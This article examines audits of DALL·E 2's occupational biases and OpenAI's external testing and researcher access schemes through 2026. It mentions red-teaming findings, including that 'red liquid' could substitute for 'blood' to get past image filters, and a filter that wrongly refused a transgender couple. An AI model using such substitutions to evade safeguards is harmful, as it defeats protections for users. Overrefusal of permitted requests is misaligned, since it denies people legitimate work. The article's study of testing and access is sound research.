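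For "CEO" and "director", more than 97% of DALL·E 2's pictures fell into one group, which was defined by pictures that came mostly from prompts that asked for white or Caucasian men, or that left out gender or ethnicity. The figure measures resemblance to those pictures, so it doesn't mean that 97% showed white men. Women hold 29% of chief executive jobs and 40% of director jobs in the US statistics used for comparison. Across all occupations, 74% of DALL·E 2's pictures fell into the first group, against 47% for Stable Diffusion 1.4. The group associated most with Black women received 0.1% of DALL·E 2's pictures, or about 30 out of 31,500.

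The version of the paper published at the NeurIPS conference uses 146 occupations and 24 groups. It divides the occupations into fifths by the share of their workers who are women, and compares that share with the percentage of pictures in groups associated with the word "woman".

| Occupations, by share of women | Women in US workforce | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 2 | DALL·E 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
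| Lowest fifth | 7.5% | 8.5% | 5.3% | 1.4% |
| Second fifth | 26.5% | 15.2% | 14.9% | 2.8% |
| Middle fifth | 47.1% | 32.2% | 23.1% | 6.0% |
| Fourth fifth | 68.4% | 54.3% | 46.3% | 21.6% |
| Highest fifth | 86.8% | 83.0% | 78.3% | 56.3% |

DALL·E 2 exaggerated the imbalance of the US workforce. In occupations where women are almost half the workers, only 6% of its pictures fell into these groups. For Black workers, Luccioni and colleagues found that the corresponding share hardly varied by occupation, from 3.9% in the occupations with the fewest Black workers to 4.5% in those with the most, where they make up 22% of the workforce.

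*Bias in Generative AI* (Zhou, Abhishek and colleagues, 2024) also found systematic gender and racial biases in pictures of occupations generated by DALL·E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion.

### An audit at 50 images a day

*Stable Bias* would have been almost impossible during the preview. It used 32,180 pictures from DALL·E 2, made up of 31,500 occupation pictures and 680 identity pictures. According to NPR's story for Michigan Public, the preview limited users to 50 images a day, so one user would have needed 644 days to generate them all, while the preview lasted 105 days.

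The limit may have counted prompts instead. In the test by Marcus and colleagues, each prompt returned ten images by default, so the 3,218 prompts would have taken 65 days. By July a prompt returned only four images, so getting ten for each prompt would have required three attempts, or 194 days in total.

The commercial release was far more useful for large audits than early access. When the public API opened in November, it allowed 25 images every five minutes, according to The Decoder. Generating the same pictures at that rate would have taken about four and a half days. At OpenAI's July website price of $15 for 460 images, they would have cost roughly $1,050.

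### Why the results are hard to repeat

The two main audits seem to disagree about skin colour. Fraser and colleagues found a fairly balanced range in October 2022, while Luccioni and colleagues found very few pictures resembling Black people in early 2023. They used different prompts and measures, and the system they tested was probably different too. OpenAI had been adding words about race and gender to some prompts since July. Fraser and colleagues presumably used the website, since the public API did not exist yet. Luccioni and colleagues used the API, where OpenAI may not have added the words. That would explain why their pictures of chief executives were nearly all alike months after OpenAI had announced a remedy.

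Outsiders cannot settle the question, because OpenAI kept changing DALL·E 2 without releasing versions that researchers could select or cite. By May it had changed the text filters, as Jang announced. In September, OpenAI reported new techniques for detecting misuse. Luccioni and colleagues wrote that they could not tell whether they were using the same model from one day to the next. They did not have this problem with Stable Diffusion 1.4, because anyone could download that version and rerun it.

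Results from small tests vary even when nothing has changed. When Marcus and colleagues asked for an oil painting of a couple in the rain without umbrellas, five of the ten images were correct. On another attempt, with what was probably the same caption, only two were. A researcher who saw such a drop a month later could not tell whether OpenAI had changed the system or the difference was due to chance.

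It is unclear whether outsiders can still use DALL·E 2 in late 2026. Even if they can, a new audit would repeat one from 2022 only if the filters and added words were also the same. Grimm found that OpenAI had deleted the page with DALL·E's additional terms of use.

The surviving images are therefore the best evidence of how the system behaved. Luccioni and colleagues released their images and tools for browsing them, so others can check the measurements without generating new images. Fraser and colleagues kept their labels private because they did not want to help anyone build software that sorts real people by appearance.

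## What did later access schemes take from DALL·E 2?

OpenAI's practice of bringing in outsiders to test its most advanced models began with DALL·E 2. Ahmad and colleagues trace it from there through GPT-4, DALL·E 3, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1. Lama Ahmad and Pamela Mishkin, who wrote that account with two others, had also worked on the DALL·E 2 system card. OpenAI's later schemes for academics have a much weaker connection to DALL·E 2. Some resemble its research preview, but OpenAI did not mention DALL·E 2 when it announced them.

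### From one red team to a standing network

In 2023 OpenAI invited experts to join a Red Teaming Network, which it could call on to test models at any stage of development. It cited its past work with outsiders on DALL·E 2 and GPT-4, and said the network would "build on these earlier foundations". This is the clearest documented link between DALL·E 2 and a later scheme, though OpenAI did not say which lessons it had taken from either model.

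OpenAI had put together the DALL·E 2 team for a single launch and wanted the network to replace such arrangements. Anyone could apply until 1 December 2023. OpenAI looked for experts in subjects from chemistry to child safety, people from many countries, and speakers of more than one language. The company had acknowledged in 2022 that its mostly American safety staff were less able to judge content from other countries, and a multilingual team could help with that.

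OpenAI pays network members for each project, but a member might work as little as five hours in a year. The company decides whom to ask, and members work under non-disclosure agreements. They can still publish their own research, but what they learn on a project may stay confidential indefinitely. About half of the DALL·E 2 red team talked to WIRED in May 2022. Network members might not be free to do the same, in which case the public would have to rely on OpenAI's account of what they found.

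The network has tested at least one later image generator, the one built into GPT-4o. OpenAI (2025) used testers from the network and from Scale AI, which supplies data and testing to AI developers, and then turned thousands of their hostile conversations into automated tests. These measured how often the system produced forbidden images and how often it wrongly refused requests. Hannah Rose Kirk had found the latter problem in DALL·E 2 when its filter rejected a transgender couple.

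### Which version should testers see?

Ahmad and colleagues describe four versions of a model that a developer can give to red teamers.

Testers can see most directly what a model can do when it has no safeguards, and their results can influence the first rounds of further training. But such a model is awkward to use, its faults may disappear before release, and the developer may have to prepare a special copy. If the model has some safeguards, testers can check whether it refuses harmful requests, though they still can't judge how safe the product will be. If it also has the surrounding filters, they can test those, but it may lack the monitoring and account bans that ordinary users will face. The released product has all of these safeguards, but by then the public is already using it.

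DALL·E 2 shows why researchers need to test both the bare model and the product. The filter caused the refusal of the transgender couple, so someone who tested only the bare model would have missed it. The model itself produced the white male lawyers, but after July 2022, when OpenAI began adding words about race and gender to prompts, someone who tested only the product would have underestimated the model's bias.

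None of the four versions gives testers the model's weights or training data. Ahmad and colleagues consider these versions adequate for judging the risks of releasing a model, but accept that deeper access might help with other work, such as interpretability research, which studies how a model works internally.

They also admit that early access can give red teamers "an unfair advantage in research or business ventures", since many have their own interests in the technology. The research advantage was small for DALL·E 2 because the large bias audits came after the commercial release. A business that knew about the product in February might have gained more, since its competitors couldn't buy it until July, but there is no record of one that did.

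The Red Teaming Network partly addresses this problem, because OpenAI looks for members without conflicts of interest and tries to bring new people into each project. Confidentiality also stops testers from rushing out a paper before anyone else has seen the model, but it can delay a critical paper just as easily.

### What the later image generators kept

According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), the company drew on its DALL·E 2 work for DALL·E 3's lists of blocked words and the design of its red teaming. It also extended DALL·E 2's method for filtering training images, but loosened the broad filters for sex and violence and added narrower ones, partly because the broad filters had removed too many pictures of women.

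In an early trial of DALL·E 3, the people in the pictures were mostly white, young and female. OpenAI said the new system's biases resembled those of DALL·E 2. The resemblance holds for race and Western settings, but outside audits had found that DALL·E 2 drew mostly men. The looser filters may have contributed to this reversal, though OpenAI did not report testing that.

OpenAI also kept adding words to prompts, and this time it explained what it was doing. ChatGPT rewrote vague requests to include more varied descriptions of people. In one failure shown in the card, a request for tiny potato kings produced a prompt that placed a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman among the potato citizens.

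The card names 16 outside testers, including Kirk. Tests of early versions showed that "red liquid" could still stand in for "blood", a trick NPR had described during the DALL·E 2 preview. OpenAI responded to such weaknesses with several layers of protection, including software that checked the finished image as well as the prompt.

Before release, OpenAI gave a prototype to a small number of ChatGPT users and some trusted users on Discord. It analysed more than 100,000 of the ChatGPT group's requests and found about 3,500 images of public figures, including some whom users had not named. It then strengthened its filters against such images. This trial closely resembles the 2022 preview, but OpenAI did not say it had copied the idea.

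By 2026 outside testers had almost disappeared from published accounts of image generators. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) describes tests in which the company wrote prompts designed to produce forbidden images. In the standard mode, 685 of 3,112 images broke the rules, and the safeguards caught all but 27 of those 685. The only individual tester mentioned is "a bioweapons expert", whom OpenAI asked to check pictures that might help a novice make dangerous substances. The expert judged a few accurate enough to help, and OpenAI tightened the safeguards. OpenAI did not say whether the expert worked for the company.

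OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, for the successor released in September, describes automated tests and mentions no outside testers. OpenAI may still have used some, and its automated prompts may draw on earlier red teamers' work. Such tests take little effort to repeat and make versions easy to compare, but they check for violations that OpenAI has already defined. Neither card reports a test for demographic bias, the 2022 red team's best-known finding.

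### The Researcher Access Program today

In 2022 OpenAI reportedly promised long-term researchers access to the "underlying model", but its Researcher Access Program now offers only API credits. Researchers can apply for up to $1,000 in credits, which expire after 12 months and work only with publicly available models. On an earlier form, *Researcher Access Program Application*, OpenAI asked applicants which of the "models available for researchers" they wanted, so it may once have offered more than its public models.

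OpenAI's Researcher Access Program subsidises research on released products and does not offer early access. According to the *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, applicants must be currently affiliated with a university or other research organisation, or work for a nonprofit that does research. OpenAI checks that applicants are genuine and that their proposals fit its priorities. It reviews applications in March, June, September and December, and successful applicants usually get their credits four to six weeks after a review. Under these rules, someone who applied on the day OpenAI announced DALL·E 2 would have received credits in July or August 2022, when the preview was ending or already over.

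How many images $1,000 buys depends on their quality. OpenAI now charges by the token, a small unit of output. OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.5 Flare* lists $30 per million image tokens for a September 2026 model but gives no price per image. GPT Image 2 has the same token rates, and Yingtu AI's *GPT Image 2 API Price* (2026) reproduces OpenAI's example prices for a square picture from that model. The last column below applies these prices to the 32,180 DALL·E 2 pictures that Luccioni and colleagues used in *Stable Bias*.

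| Quality | Price per image | Images for $1,000 | Cost of 32,180 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $0.006 | about 167,000 | $193 |
| Medium | $0.053 | about 18,900 | $1,706 |
| High | $0.211 | about 4,700 | $6,790 |

A full grant would therefore pay for an audit of that size at low quality but not at medium, ignoring the small charge for prompts. It would easily cover a study like that of Fraser and colleagues, which used 408 images from DALL·E 2. Generating that many would cost $86 even at high quality.

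The lowest paid tier for GPT-Image-2.5 Flare allows five images a minute, the same rate as DALL·E 2's public API in November 2022. The highest tier allows 250, which would cut the larger audit from four and a half days to a little over two hours. OpenAI also now offers dated versions of the model, so researchers can keep using the same one, an assurance Luccioni and colleagues did not have with DALL·E 2. But OpenAI does not promise that the filters around a dated version will stay the same.

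### OpenAI's 2026 schemes

OpenAI announced a Safety Fellowship on 6 April 2026, four years to the day after DALL·E 2, but the two seem otherwise unconnected. Fellows work on safety research from September 2026 to February 2027 and are expected to produce a paper, dataset or similar result. They get a stipend, mentors and API credits, but no access to OpenAI's internal systems (OpenAI, 2026). Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (2026) notes that researchers in such fellowships usually have no direct authority over product releases, and the DALL·E 2 red team also had none.

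The Economic Research Exchange, announced in June, offers much more money. Each project gets $25,000 plus $7,500 a month for a research assistant, or $115,000 over a full year. Researchers also get approved data on how people use OpenAI's products, but never users' conversations. In 2022 outsiders had to rely on OpenAI's own account of how people were using DALL·E 2, so the exchange gives researchers deeper access, though only for economic questions. A non-disclosure agreement covers the data. OpenAI (2026) promises researchers independence in design and analysis, but they must coordinate publication through its review process.

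ChatGPT for Academic Researchers is far larger and has a different purpose, which is to help scientists use AI in their own fields. In July 2026 OpenAI offered places to 100,000 people. The first round drew more than 13,000 applications, representing up to 65,000 people, and OpenAI announced a lottery for the first 10,000 places in *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026). In November it raised the total to 200,000 and opened 50,000 new grants, first come, first served, according to OpenAI's *Broadening access to AI for scientists*.

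A lottery is fairer than the 2022 preview, which had more places for friends of the company than for researchers. However, the eligible fields in OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* include computer science, physics and biology but no social sciences, so the program would not help many of the people who wanted to study DALL·E 2's social effects.

| Scheme | Who chooses | When access comes | What participants can see | What OpenAI provides |
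|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 2 red team (2022) | OpenAI, by invitation | Before the announcement | Prompts and images | Unclear |
| DALL·E 2 research preview (2022) | OpenAI, then a waitlist | Before the paid beta | Prompts and images | Free images |
| Red Teaming Network (2023) | OpenAI, from applicants | Before or after release | The model or feature under test | Pay for each project |
| Researcher Access Program (current terms) | OpenAI, four times a year | After release | Public models through the API | Up to $1,000 in credits |
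| Safety Fellowship (2026) | OpenAI, from applicants | No early access promised | Models through the API, no internal systems | Stipend, credits and mentors |
| Economic Research Exchange (2026) | OpenAI, from proposals | After release | Approved usage data, no conversations | $25,000 plus $7,500 a month |
| ChatGPT for Academic Researchers (2026) | Lottery at first, then first come, first served | After release | ChatGPT | Up to a year of ChatGPT Plus under current terms |

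Of the five later schemes, only the Red Teaming Network is documented as drawing on early access to DALL·E 2. The Researcher Access Program cannot have resulted from it, because OpenAI was already directing researchers to that program in April 2022.

### Is sampling access enough?

Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, reviewed 66 papers on AI safety and interviewed 12 researchers. They concluded that sending prompts and reading outputs is enough for many current tests of how models behave, but much less useful for explaining that behaviour. Only six of the papers relied entirely on an API. Five of those evaluated models, and none were among the 25 interpretability papers.

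The counts alone do not show that restricted access prevented research. Bucknall and Trager began with papers from AI companies, whose staff could use their own models and had little need for an API. Their categories were also designed for language models. The interviews provide stronger evidence. Seven researchers, all based mainly at universities, said that a lack of suitable access could decide whether they took on a project.

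Missing information can also undermine a finished study. Bucknall and Trager describe a researcher who attributed a model's behaviour to a kind of training. After publication, it emerged that the model had never been trained that way. People who audited DALL·E 2 ran a similar risk when they could not tell whether OpenAI had added words to their prompts.

OpenAI lists interpretability among the Researcher Access Program's areas of interest and asks how its models work "mechanistically", but the program offers only API credits. One of the researchers interviewed said that interpretability work currently needs full access to the model's code.

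Bucknall and Trager recommend a research API with stable versions, more information about training, and the ability to train a model further. They also want developers to provide families of related models that differ in one respect, such as size. OpenAI, for example, used filtered and unfiltered GLIDE models in its work on DALL·E 2's training data. Outsiders with access to both could have checked OpenAI's finding about the scarcity of women, and its fix for the problem, without seeing either model's weights.

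### The developers' objections

OpenAI and Anthropic say that keeping weights private helps prevent misuse, according to Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access*. This is a reasonable argument, since anyone with the weights can run the model without the developer's filters, as people did with Stable Diffusion. Bucknall and Trager also take commercial risks seriously. Rivals can train an imitation on a model's outputs, and even knowing the model's size may encourage them to build a bigger one. To limit these risks, Bucknall and Trager suggest giving deeper access only to more trusted researchers and letting a board independent of the company's own research decide who gets it.

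Another obstacle is that external red teaming takes a lot of time and money, according to Ahmad and colleagues, who add that unfinished versions of a model can need separate technical support. They also warn that testers may find ways around the safeguards, and that these methods would help criminals if they became public.

These are strong reasons not to hand out weights freely, but they do little to justify preventing an approved researcher from seeing which words the system has added to a prompt.

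### Protection for independent testers

Researchers who test safeguards also risk losing their accounts. In 2024 *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* proposed that developers protect good-faith safety research from lawsuits and account suspensions. The Researcher Access Program offers less protection. OpenAI says it supports responsible safety research, but it still holds researchers to its usage policies. Researchers who believe OpenAI warned or suspended them by mistake can appeal.

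An appeal helps a researcher whose harmless prompts were flagged, but it is much less useful to one who deliberately entered forbidden prompts to test the filter, because OpenAI could reasonably reply that it had made no mistake. OpenAI already checks the identity and proposals of people who apply for credits, so it could permit those it accepts to run specified tests that its policies would otherwise forbid.

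OpenAI would still decide who tests its products and what happens to the results. Ahmad and colleagues write that red teaming needs "externally specified thresholds" and a way to hold developers accountable for the risks testers find, but OpenAI's published terms for its current schemes provide neither.
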